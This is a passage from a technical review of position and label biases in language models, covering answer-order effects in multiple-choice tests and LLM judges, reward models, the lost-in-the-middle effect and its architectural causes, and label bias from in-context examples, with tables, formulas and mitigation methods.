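Li and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model greatly reduces the bias. These numbers support that only for the step from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, where the spread more than halves. Every larger Qwen3 model has a wider spread than the 8B model, and the 235B model's is nearly twice as wide. DeepSeek-V4 has more than twice the parameters of DeepSeek-V3.2 and five times the spread. Among the six models of known size other than the smallest, total parameters and spread are practically uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.03).

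Li and colleagues also base their claim on prompts with examples and prompts that ask for reasoning. Averaged over all four prompt styles, the spread is 20.7 points for the 1.7B model and between 3.8 and 8.2 for all the others. Again, it does not decline steadily after the first increase in model size.

Ordering the models by active parameters makes part of the pattern clearer. Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, which puts it between the 1.7B and 8B models. The values for these three models then fall steadily with size, from 15.3 to 8.6 to 6.6. The 235B model, with 22 billion active parameters, is still an exception. Its value is 12.1, well above those of both the 8B and 32B models.

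Differences in training could explain the exception. The Qwen team distilled its smaller assistants from larger ones, while DeepSeek and OpenAI used different data and training methods. Testing the effect of scale alone would require base models, or assistants with identical post-training. The Llama 2 base models come closest to that, and among them the fall continues to 70 billion parameters.

Choosing a larger open model has not reliably avoided the problem. Ok and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters on questions with at least three options. Moving the correct answer from letter to letter changed accuracy by 16.7 points on average. In 15 per cent of comparisons between two models, the order of the options determined which model scored higher.

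GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest closed model in the same study, looks much steadier. It changed its answer on 1.6 per cent of 535 MMLU questions when the researchers moved the options, and on 1.7 per cent when they repeated the prompt unchanged. A conservative statistical test found no letter preference in it or in the two other OpenAI models. However, MMLU is easy for models of this generation, so few of its questions are close calls for them. A harder test could still expose a preference.

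### Isolated failures in other languages

Li and colleagues also moved the correct answer to different positions in translations of MMLU. They asked the models to think step by step on the translated questions, which usually narrows the spread in results across positions, so the fair comparison is with English results from the same kind of prompt.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
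|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Each translated test had 1,425 questions per position, so chance could produce a spread of about two points, but not one of 20 or 30. The large spreads are isolated to particular pairings of model and language. Qwen3-32B has a spread of 29.5 points in Arabic but is steady in four other languages, while GPT-5.2 has its one large spread in Chinese, where the much smaller Qwen3-32B has almost none.

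Weaker knowledge of a language would leave a model nearly undecided on more questions, which may explain the generally wider spreads of Qwen3-1.7B, which average 18.1 points outside English. But it is a poor explanation for a single spike in an otherwise steady model. Scoring could also be a cause. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if its label matched exactly, so a model that sometimes wrote a label in another script or form would lose marks, possibly more at one letter than at another. Whatever the cause, a model that is stable in English may not be stable in other languages, even if it is a frontier model.

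### First and last options in the Salamandra models

The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, compares two sizes of a European multilingual model before and after tuning. The tuning was supervised fine-tuning without preference optimization, so the report offers a rare look at that stage alone. The researchers asked each ARC question four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn. They then compared how often the models chose A, and how often they chose D, with how often they chose the two middle options.

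The reported effect size, φ, is zero if answers are spread across the compared options as evenly as expected, and it grows as the spread becomes more uneven. By a common convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| Model | First option, ARC Easy | First option, ARC Challenge | Last option, ARC Easy | Last option, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
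| 7B base | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2B tuned | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 7B tuned | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The 7B model has a smaller effect than the 2B model in every column. Instruction tuning nearly eliminated the preference for the first option, which was very large in the 2B base model. It increased the last-option effect, slightly in the 7B model and clearly in the 2B model. The report's figures contradict its text, which says that the base models have the larger last-option effects.

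The name of that second effect is also misleading, because φ has no sign and is as large when a model avoids D as when it favours D. The *Salamandra Technical Report* notes that the models still chose B more often than D, and interprets the result as another preference for early options. The tuned 2B model no longer answers A far too often, but its answers are still uneven among B, C and D, which a test for first-option preference alone would miss.

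The fall in first-option preference is consistent with the improvement in Llama 2 7B after tuning. These tests stop at 7 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the increase in Llama 2 70B was typical of large models. Because the first option was always labelled A, they also don't show whether tuning removed a preference for the letter or for the position.

### Swapping two responses in front of a judge

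Developers often use a language model to judge which of two responses to a question is better. The responses may be labeled "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2". If the model picks the first response, then picks the first again after the order is swapped, it has chosen each response once, so its verdicts don't show which is better.

Early work found that GPT-4 tended to favor Assistant 1. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that it could be favoring the number 1 or whichever came first, just as a model that favors option A could be favoring the letter or the position.

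As with multiple-choice answers, counting how often each position wins can hide how often the order changes the verdict. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of responses in both orders and changes its preference on 30 of them, choosing whichever response comes first in 24 pairs and whichever comes second in 6. The first position then wins only 59 per cent of the 200 verdicts, although almost a third of the comparisons are unreliable.

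Ok and colleagues discuss two audits of language-model judges that report both quantities. Both found more reversals when the two responses were close in quality, as expected if content and bonus add together. One also found that the favoured place could change between tasks, so a correction fitted on one kind of question may be wrong for another.

With two responses, averaging the results from both orders cancels the bonus for coming first. If the better response leads by $m$ and the first place carries a bonus $b$, its lead is $m+b$ in one order and $m-b$ in the other, which average to $m$. This works less well with four options. Reversing the list swaps A with D and B with C, so averaging turns a bonus for A alone into a smaller bonus shared by A and D. Ok and colleagues estimate that about half of a typical model's letter preference, measured by its standard deviation, remains after this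 averaging.

Asking in both orders also seems a better use of money than asking repeatedly in one order. Didenko and colleagues cite an older test in which GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts 60.9 per cent of the time with six repeats, and 62.5 per cent when part of the same budget went to changing the order. The gain is small, but repeating a question in the same order averages out only random variation and can't remove a fixed preference for the first response.

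### Reward models have the preference too

A reward model, which scores responses during post-training, normally reads one response at a time, so it has no first or second response to choose between, but the options within a question still come in some order. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a public ranking, by moving the correct option from A to D and checking whether the correct answer still got the highest score. A second version of the test put the options in a sentence, separated by commas, with the correct one first or last.

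All five reward models had a statistically significant position bias, with deviations of 2 to 28 per cent across answer positions. The oldest, built on a small language model, DeBERTa, strongly favoured the last option. The newer ones each consistently preferred at least one option over the others, so the bias persists in better reward models.

Fein and colleagues could reduce it without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal vectors over two contrasting sets of examples and took the difference as the direction $p$, scaled to length one, that represents position. They then removed that direction from each new vector $h$:

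$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

This significantly reduced the variation across positions in three of the five models. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. In those three models, at least, much of the bias seems to lie along a single direction that can be removed with little loss of accuracy.

Post-training pushes an assistant toward whatever the reward model scores highly, so if correct answers score higher at one position than at another, the assistant gets a slightly stronger push toward that position. This could explain the letter preferences of some tuned models, but Fein and colleagues did not train any assistants with these reward models to test it. The Salamandra results show that the balance between options can also shift in models trained without a reward model.

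## Giving more weight to the start or end of a long text

When a chatbot answers from search results, a search system puts ten or twenty passages into the prompt, and the model has to find the one that contains the answer. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether the position of that passage affects the model's answer.

### One relevant passage among twenty

Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each prompt contained one Wikipedia passage with the answer, plus distractors, which were passages that a search system rated as relevant but that lacked the answer. The question came last. The researchers varied the position of the passage with the answer and counted a response as correct if it included the answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent for prompts with 20 passages.

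| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

With no passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 56.1 per cent of the questions correctly from memory, which was better than it did with the relevant passage in tenth place. The U-shaped curve of accuracy against the relevant passage's position became known as the lost-in-the-middle effect. Its depth ranged from 22 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 4 in Claude 1.3. Using random Wikipedia passages as distractors made the task easier but did not remove the curve.

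Instruction tuning did not create the U-shaped curve in MPT-30B, although it could teach a model to concentrate on the start, because fine-tuning prompts often begin with the instruction. The base version already had the curve, with nearly 10 points between its best and worst positions, against about 4 for the tuned version. In Llama 2, the result depended on size. The 7B models, base and chat, favoured passages near the end and showed little preference for the start, while the 13B and 70B models favoured both ends. Post-training cut the gap from 20 points to 10 in the 13B model and changed it little in the 70B model. The preference for the start was therefore stronger in the larger Llama 2 models, even though the option-order bias of the base versions shrank with size.

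### Why the first and last tokens have an advantage

Part of the explanation lies in the design of the network. Most language models have a causal mask, which lets each token take information from itself and earlier tokens but never from later ones. Consider a text of three tokens, in a network whose attention heads spread their weight evenly over everything they can read. In the first layer, the third token takes a third of its information from each token. In the second layer it does the same, but half of the second token's vector now comes from the first token, and so does a third of its own. The first token's share of the result is

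$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}\right)=\frac{11}{18},$$

or 61 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the second token and 11 per cent for the third. The first token reaches the output directly and through every token after it, while the last token has only one route.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100 per cent as the number of layers grows. The proof assumes that the weights stay within bounds, but it doesn't depend on what the text says. Real models with dozens of layers don't behave this way, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the difference to residual connections: because each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, part of the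 vector passes through unmixed. They write the mixing at layer $t$ as

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)},$$

where $A^{(t)}$ contains the shares that each token takes from the tokens it can read, $I$ leaves every token as it was, and $\lambda_t$ is the weight of attention. Multiplying these matrices over all layers gives each input token's share in the last position, from which the model predicts the next word. Applied to the three-token example, the formula gives these shares in per cent:

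| Layers | Weight of attention | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61 | 28 | 11 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 32 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 56 | 24 | 20 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 31 | 21 | 48 |

Two layers with a residual connection produce a U-shaped preference for the start and end of the text. Adding two more layers of the same kind shifts the weight toward the first token and removes the U, but it returns if each of the four layers mixes half as much. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved a general version of this result. As a network gets deeper, the first token ends up with all the weight if the sum of the attention weights grows without limit, but not if the sum stays finite. Depth alone therefore doesn't determine how strongly a model prefers the start.

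Position encodings, which give the model information about the order of tokens, usually favour nearby text. ALiBi, one of the simplest, lowers an attention score by $m$ for every token of distance. In Wu and colleagues' attention-only analysis, this penalty and the causal mask together put the greatest influence at a distance of about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m-1}$$

tokens from the current one, where $t$ is the number of layers. With $m = 0.5$, the peak is 37 tokens back in a network of 24 layers and 74 tokens back in one of 48. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which the Qwen models use, has a similar but weaker effect in the same analysis.

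Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predictions with ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured a token's influence by how much a small change in its input vector would alter the probability of the predicted next word. On average, the predicted influence was out of place by 9% of the text's length, compared with 62% for the attention-only theory. However, the predictions used attention weights from the trained models, so the match doesn't show that the curve exists before training.

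*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) looked for this bias in an untrained model. A 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights already had a U-shaped pattern, in which the start and end of the text had more influence than the middle. Removing RoPE, the model's position encoding, barely changed this pattern. The trained version kept the U shape but added sharp spikes at the boundaries between documents. These results describe influence rather than accuracy, and neither theory predicts how many answers a model will get wrong when the relevant passage is in the middle.

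*Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that has no causal mask and so can read in both directions. The model found the answer at every position in texts of up to 4,000 tokens. In longer texts, it did better the closer the answer was to the response, and did not improve again at the start. This fits the idea that the mask produces the preference for the start. But the mask can't be the only cause, because Liu and colleagues found a U-shaped curve in Flan-UL2, whose encoder also reads in both directions, once the input exceeded its training length of 2,048 tokens. Below that length, its scores at the best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 points.

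### Deeper models don't show a larger effect

Wu and colleagues' analysis predicts that deeper networks favor the start of a text more strongly, and large models are usually deeper than small ones. Li and colleagues repeated the 20-document test with current models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. The table gives the spread in accuracy, in points, across five positions of the relevant document.

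| Model | English | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The average spread between positions falls from 8.0 to 2.2 points as models grow. Two thirds of that fall comes between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the spread is almost flat from there to DeepSeek-V4's 1.6 trillion. Some of the remaining spread is probably chance, since each position had only 500 questions per language and a spread can't be negative. Most models still did better with the document at either end than in the middle.

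Qwen3-235B has more than three times as many layers as Qwen3-1.7B but less than half the spread. The theory compares networks that differ only in depth, whereas these models also differ in width and training, so this result doesn't refute it. A larger model may already know more of the answers, in which case the position of the document makes no difference. Li and colleagues also drew their distractors at random, so most were easy to rule out.

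Large losses return when the distractors are harder. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of a long text, with 50 problems per condition. When the surrounding text was other maths problems with solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 per cent of the problems placed at the end of a 64,000-token text and 8 per cent of those placed in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 32 points lower in the middle, while three other recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stayed within 6 points. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four recent models lost between 16 and 56 points across the lengths tested.

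In the five older models, 76 per cent of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the text matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22 per cent for problems at the end. Much of the failure therefore seems to be confusion between similar problems. Repeating the right problem at the end of an 8,000-token text brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal accuracy for problems at the end.

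Position bias may matter less in practical search settings. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work by Cuconasu and colleagues in which the bias became marginal in such settings, because position affected misleading passages as much as useful ones.

### How training can hide the tendency or create it

An attention score depends on both content and position, and training can make position matter less by strengthening the part that comes from content. Suppose an attention head divides its weight among 20 passages with otherwise equal scores, and a match with the question raises the right passage's score by 2. That passage then receives 28 per cent of the weight. If the architecture lowers its score by 1 because it is in the middle, its share falls to 13 per cent. In a better-trained head, the match might raise the score by 6, and the same handicap would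 only reduce the share from 96 to 89 per cent. A distractor that resembles the right passage also gets a higher score, so the handicap matters again, which would fit the results with unsolved maths problems.

Training can also produce the U. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find an item in a list of eight. When the right item was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured the start, and deeper ones did so more strongly, but there was no U. The U appeared when the training data always put the right item first or last and the network had a position encoding. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, varied the training task instead. Models trained to recall a whole list did so almost perfectly at every position, and models trained to recall only the latest items favoured the end. Models trained on both tasks at once were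 worst at recalling items in the middle.

If training data can cause the curve, fine-tuning on different data should be able to flatten it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes fine-tuning Mistral-7B on synthetic questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, where the answer could depend on a short segment anywhere in the text. This largely overcame the loss of accuracy on information in the middle. In MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, Wu likewise advises developers who know their data are biased to fine-tune the model as well as change its design. General post-training is less reliable, and it barely changed the curve of Llama 2 70B.

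### Near the context limit, only the end keeps its advantage

*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) measures the length of a text as a share of the model's context window, which is the longest text the model can take in. For example, 8,000 tokens fill the window of Llama 3 70B but only 6 per cent of the window of Llama 3.1 70B. The paper tests six instruction-tuned models, with the relevant sentences placed at the start, middle or end of otherwise irrelevant text.

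The U-shaped pattern was clearest when the text filled no more than half the context window. Beyond that, accuracy stayed high when the relevant information came last, but when it came first, accuracy fell to the same level as for the middle or lower. With a full window, Llama 3 70B did best on reasoning questions when the relevant sentences came last and worst when they came first.

This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Tests with fewer than 6,000 tokens found that models did worse with information in the middle, but a test with about 100,000 tokens did not. *HELMET* (2024), which tested texts of up to 128,000 tokens, also found that models mostly favoured the end and often did better with the middle than with the start.

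Veseli and colleagues suggest that models may have trained mostly on short texts. In that case, a model would have had little training in using information from far back in a nearly full window. A position encoding that favours nearby text could also reduce the weight given to the start as a text grows, but that effect should depend on the number of tokens rather than the share of the window they fill.

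The study also tested retrieval separately from reasoning. For example, a text might state that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question asked whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states, and the reasoning question asked whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which must be inferred. Qwen2.5-32B got 82 per cent of the reasoning questions right when it had also answered the matching retrieval question correctly, and 38 per cent when it had not. When retrieval succeeded, position made little difference, so position seems to lower accuracy mainly by affecting retrieval.

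### Changing one number in each token's vector

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, reduced the bias without retraining. They observed that the causal mask leaves a trace of each token's position in its vector. In layers 2 to 8 of Mistral-7B, they stopped the tokens of the relevant item from attending to anything before them, which made those tokens resemble the first ones in the text. Later layers then gave the item more attention, almost as much in the middle of the text as at the start.

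The researchers next averaged the vectors from 2,000 random strings and looked for single dimensions whose values rise or fall steadily with position. They picked one such dimension per model and multiplied it by a factor below 1, such as 0.5, 0 or −1. They applied this change only in the middle layers, and only when computing the last token's attention to the rest of the text. They chose the dimension and factor by testing on 100 examples.

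One test was to find the value for a given key in a list of 140 random key-value pairs, about 10,000 tokens long. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the change, by the pair's position. The averages cover five positions.

| Model | Start | Middle | End | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 98.6 → 97.6 | 62.4 → 97.6 | 100.0 → 99.6 | 82.3 → 97.5 |
| MPT-30B chat | 71.4 → 99.0 | 31.6 → 48.6 | 74.0 → 69.4 | 50.7 → 65.9 |
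| Vicuna-13B | 95.6 → 97.2 | 64.2 → 80.8 | 18.2 → 35.4 | 62.2 → 73.1 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 74.2 → 41.2 | 70.4 → 49.6 | 86.8 → 84.8 | 71.0 → 53.9 |

The gains of 15 points for Gemma and MPT are large for a change to one dimension out of thousands, but Llama 2 13B lost 17 points. Llama 2 7B improved on average, from 55.6 to 63.8 per cent, but its accuracy on information at the start of the text fell from 77.6 to 63.6 per cent. On questions about 20 documents, the method raised average accuracy by up to 9.3 points, though accuracy at the start again sometimes fell. MMLU scores hardly changed in the three models Yu and colleagues checked, and most averages on a broader set of long-document tasks also hardly changed. A badly chosen dimension or too large a factor could still damage a model severely. Newer models such as Qwen2.5 already solved retrieval tests of this kind almost perfectly, so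 the method could improve little there.

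## Following the labels in a prompt's examples

The order of the solved examples in a prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews from SST-2, a standard sentiment test, and changed their order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3 per cent, barely better than guessing, to 93.4 per cent.

### Three label preferences in GPT-3

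GPT-3 tended to repeat the label that was most common among the examples. A prompt with one example is the extreme case, because it contains only one label. On DBPedia, a test with 14 topics, adding one example lowered average accuracy from 36.0 to 25.9 per cent, and Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model repeating that example's label. GPT-3 also repeated example answers on factual questions. After four examples, 50.2 per cent of its answers repeated one from the examples, although a repeat was correct only 24.7 per cent of the time.

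The last example had extra influence, which could outweigh the majority label. After three Positive reviews and then one Negative review, GPT-3 answered Negative nearly 90 per cent of the time. On the factual questions, the model overused the answer to the first example by 8.5 percentage points and the answer to the fourth by 16.1.

GPT-3 favored some labels even before any example appeared. It chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, where the two topics are equally common. Zhao and colleagues call this common-token bias, because the model tended to choose labels whose names were more common on the web (correlation 0.67).

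### Dividing out the preference

These biases often shift all of a model's probabilities in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 rated far too many reviews Positive. Raising the probability required for a Positive answer from 50 to 68 per cent would have made it right 94 per cent of the time.

Zhao and colleagues estimate the shift by replacing the review with a text that has no content, such as "N/A". After the examples "Subpar acting" and "Beautiful film", GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8 per cent chance of being Positive. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input. Suppose the model rates a new review 58 per cent Positive and 42 per cent Negative. Then

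$$\text{Positive: } \frac{0.58}{0.618} = 0.94, \qquad \text{Negative: } \frac{0.42}{0.382} = 1.10,$$

and the answer changes to Negative. In logarithms, the correction subtracts 0.48 from the log-odds of Positive, which were 0.32, and leaves −0.16. It is the same kind of fixed bonus that Zheng and colleagues removed from option letters, and removing it changes only close calls, here the reviews rated between 50 and 61.8 per cent Positive. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

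The weak point of contextual calibration is its assumption that "N/A" is neutral. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that using "N/A" to correct GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, tilted its answers towards Positive on sentiment tasks. In the instruction-tuned models that Reif and Schwartz tested, the correction made label bias considerably worse. Reif and Schwartz had more success using the examples already in the prompt. Their method removes one example at a time, asks the model to classify it using the others, and estimates the bias from the resulting probabilities. With 8 or 16 examples, this reduced bias more than contextual calibration did, though a considerable amount remained.

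### Why larger models kept a bias from the task's vocabulary

Words typical of a task can also bias a model toward one label. Fei and colleagues had GPT-J label tweets as hateful or neutral. It favoured neither label when they replaced the tweet with random English words, but when they drew the random words from the tweets in the test, it gave "hate" a probability of 95 per cent, although the two classes were almost equally common. Medical notes could have a similar effect on a model choosing between "sick" and "healthy", because texts with medical vocabulary are more often about sick people.

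On three tasks with a strong bias of this kind, GPT-3 models did not improve consistently between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Fei and colleagues trace the bias to associations between words and labels that a model learns in pretraining. A larger model trained on similar text would learn those associations too, which would explain why larger models weren't consistently better.

More examples didn't help either. The table shows the largest GPT-3's macro-F1 scores, which give each label equal weight, on the three tasks. The correction divides the model's label probabilities by their averages on random words from the task.

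| Examples in the prompt | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.5 | 61.4 |
| 8 | 47.4 | 61.8 |
| 16 | 48.0 | 63.1 |

Text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3, scored 58.5 with eight examples and 71.9 after the correction. It was better than GPT-3 even before the correction, but it still had a large bias.

### Label bias by size and tuning

Reif and Schwartz ran a broader comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on 279 tasks. With two examples or none, the relative standard deviation of accuracy across labels was at least 0.6 for every model and about 0.9 for the base models, so the models mostly succeeded on some labels and failed on others. Eight examples lowered the deviation to around 0.4, and further examples made little difference.

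RSD also fell with size and with tuning. BiasScore was often higher in larger models and in tuned ones, which could be partly because their logits were larger. The results may overstate the benefit of tuning for the Llama 2 chat models, because their fine-tuning data overlapped with the collection the tests came from.

To isolate majority-label bias, Reif and Schwartz varied the mix of labels among eight examples on 197 two-label tasks. Bias barely increased until at least seven of the eight examples had the same label, and tuned models were less sensitive than base models. This effect is much weaker than the one in GPT-3, possibly because these models were newer and the result averages many tasks, including some where the examples matter little. The *Salamandra Technical Report* measured how closely each model's answers followed the majority label when the prompt contained four SST-2 reviews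 with an uneven mix of labels. It found weaker effects in larger and instruction-tuned models.

However, not every model tolerates uneven examples on every task. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Karan Gupta and others, which found that the amount of imbalance a model can withstand varies widely. In *BiasICL* (2025), models that read images as well as text had no such threshold. They diagnosed skin cancer in photographs, or a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, more often as the share of positive examples grew, and the increase was mostly close to linear.

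### Examples with reversed labels

Other experiments seem to contradict the finding that larger models depend less on the labels in a prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples, so that good reviews were Negative and bad ones Positive. They scored the model's answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the reversal perfectly would score close to zero, while one that ignored it would keep its accuracy. Each label had 16 examples, so a preference for the most common label could not explain the result.

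When the labels in the examples were reversed, small models lost little accuracy, but text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, which means it mostly adopted the reversed labels. Size was not the only factor, because the largest GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. Larger models also lost more accuracy among Google's PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, which had the same training data.

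Instruction tuning, by contrast, made PaLM less likely to follow reversed labels. When every label in the examples was reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent, while that of Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, never fell clearly below chance. Yet when Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat its base model by 9.6 points. They conclude that tuning improved the model's ability to learn from examples but increased its reliance on the ordinary meaning of labels even more.

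This result may be specific to the tuning data. Flan-PaLM was tuned on tasks with natural-language labels. Text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, yet it readily followed reversed labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols. This restored the ability to follow reversed labels in models of every size tested, although the training data contained none.

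Reversing the labels also affects newer small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of film reviews.

| Examples | SST-2 (%) | IMDB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 92.4 |
| Eight, correct labels | 92.5 | 93.7 |
| Eight, reversed labels | 47.4 | 48.4 |

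One reversed example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of a label, citing an "override rate" of zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which no answer can do, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are more informative. The model ended up near chance, so it neither ignored the examples nor adopted their rule. The largest GPT-3 also ended up near chance with four times as many examples, though on a different mix of tasks.

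### A theory of why larger models are easier to distract

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation based on a very small attention network. The network sees a few inputs with numerical labels and predicts the label of a new input. Inputs vary along several directions, some more important than others, and the network's size limits how many it can use. The best small network uses only the most important directions, while a larger network also uses the rest.

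Suppose the first $r$ directions contain everything relevant to the task. A larger network that uses $r'$ directions then has an additional squared error of about

$$\frac{r'-r}{M}\,(S+\sigma^2),$$

where $M$ is the number of examples, $S$ is the strength of the real signal and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of random error in the labels. With 16 examples, 4 useful directions, 12 directions in the larger network and a signal strength of 1, the additional error is 0.5 if the labels are exact and 1.0 if $\sigma^2$ is 1. The larger network finds accidental patterns in directions that the smaller one can't use.

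The theory accounts for random errors in the labels better than for a complete reversal. The network's prediction is proportional to the example labels, so reversing all of them reverses the prediction at any size. The network also starts with no associations for the labels, whereas a language model already associates "Positive" with praise.

Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters on five tasks with 16 examples each. As the share of reversed labels rose, the larger models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones. This effect appeared in both base and chat models and was at least as strong in the base models. When they added an irrelevant sentence to a review, Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the original review, while the 70B model attended to both.

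### A weaker preference and a stronger response

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. For a film review, a simple model of the log-odds is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Positive})}{P(\text{Negative})} = b + m + d,$$

where $b$ is a fixed preference for the label Positive, $m$ comes from the meaning of the review and the labels, and $d$ comes from the way the examples pair reviews with labels. Label bias is mostly about $b$, which is the same for every review. Reversing the labels changes the sign of $d$. The table shows how this could work with invented numbers.

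| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference, $b$ | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Meaning, $m$ (good or bad review) | ±1.5 | ±3.0 |
| Examples, $d$ | ±0.3 | ±5.0 |
| Good review, correct examples | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Bad review, correct examples | −0.8 | −7.8 |
| Good review, reversed examples | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| Bad review, reversed examples | −0.2 | 2.2 |

When the example labels are reversed, the large model gets both reviews wrong, even though its fixed bias is much smaller than the small model's. The small model still gets both right because the examples have little effect on its answers.

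Flan-PaLM fits the same scheme. If tuning raised the large model's $m$ from 3.0 to 6.0 and its $d$ from 5.0 to 5.5, a good review with reversed examples would score 0.7 and the model would answer correctly again. With the labels "Foo" and "Bar", $m$ plays no part, and the tuned model does better because its $d$ is larger.

A model that follows reversed labels has to use the content of the reviews to work out that good ones get one label and bad ones the other. This makes it a less shallow heuristic than repeating the majority label. If a user wanted "Negative" to mean a good review, the large model would be doing the task correctly. Wrong labels are harmful when they are mistakes, and a model that learns readily from examples is more easily misled by them.

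### Why repeated and nearby labels attract more attention

In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) looked for the origin of majority-label and recency bias in the attention heads of Llama-7B and GPT-J. They used "foo" and "bar" as labels, so the models had to learn from the examples. Disabling 12 heads, about 1 per cent of the total, lowered average accuracy from 87.6 to 24.4 per cent.

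In their account, early layers collect information about each example at the position of its label, and information about the new text at the end of the prompt. Attention heads in later layers then compare the end of the prompt with each label position. The better a position matches, the more attention it receives and the more the head raises the probability of its label.

A head's attention adds up to 100 per cent, so a label that occurs more often tends to receive more in total. Suppose a prompt has three Positive examples and one Negative, all with equal match scores. Positive then receives 75 per cent of the attention. If the new review resembles the Negative example, and this raises that example's score by 1, the shares are

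$$\text{Negative: } \frac{e^{1}}{3+e^{1}} = 48\%, \qquad \text{Positive: } \frac{3}{3+e^{1}} = 52\%.$$

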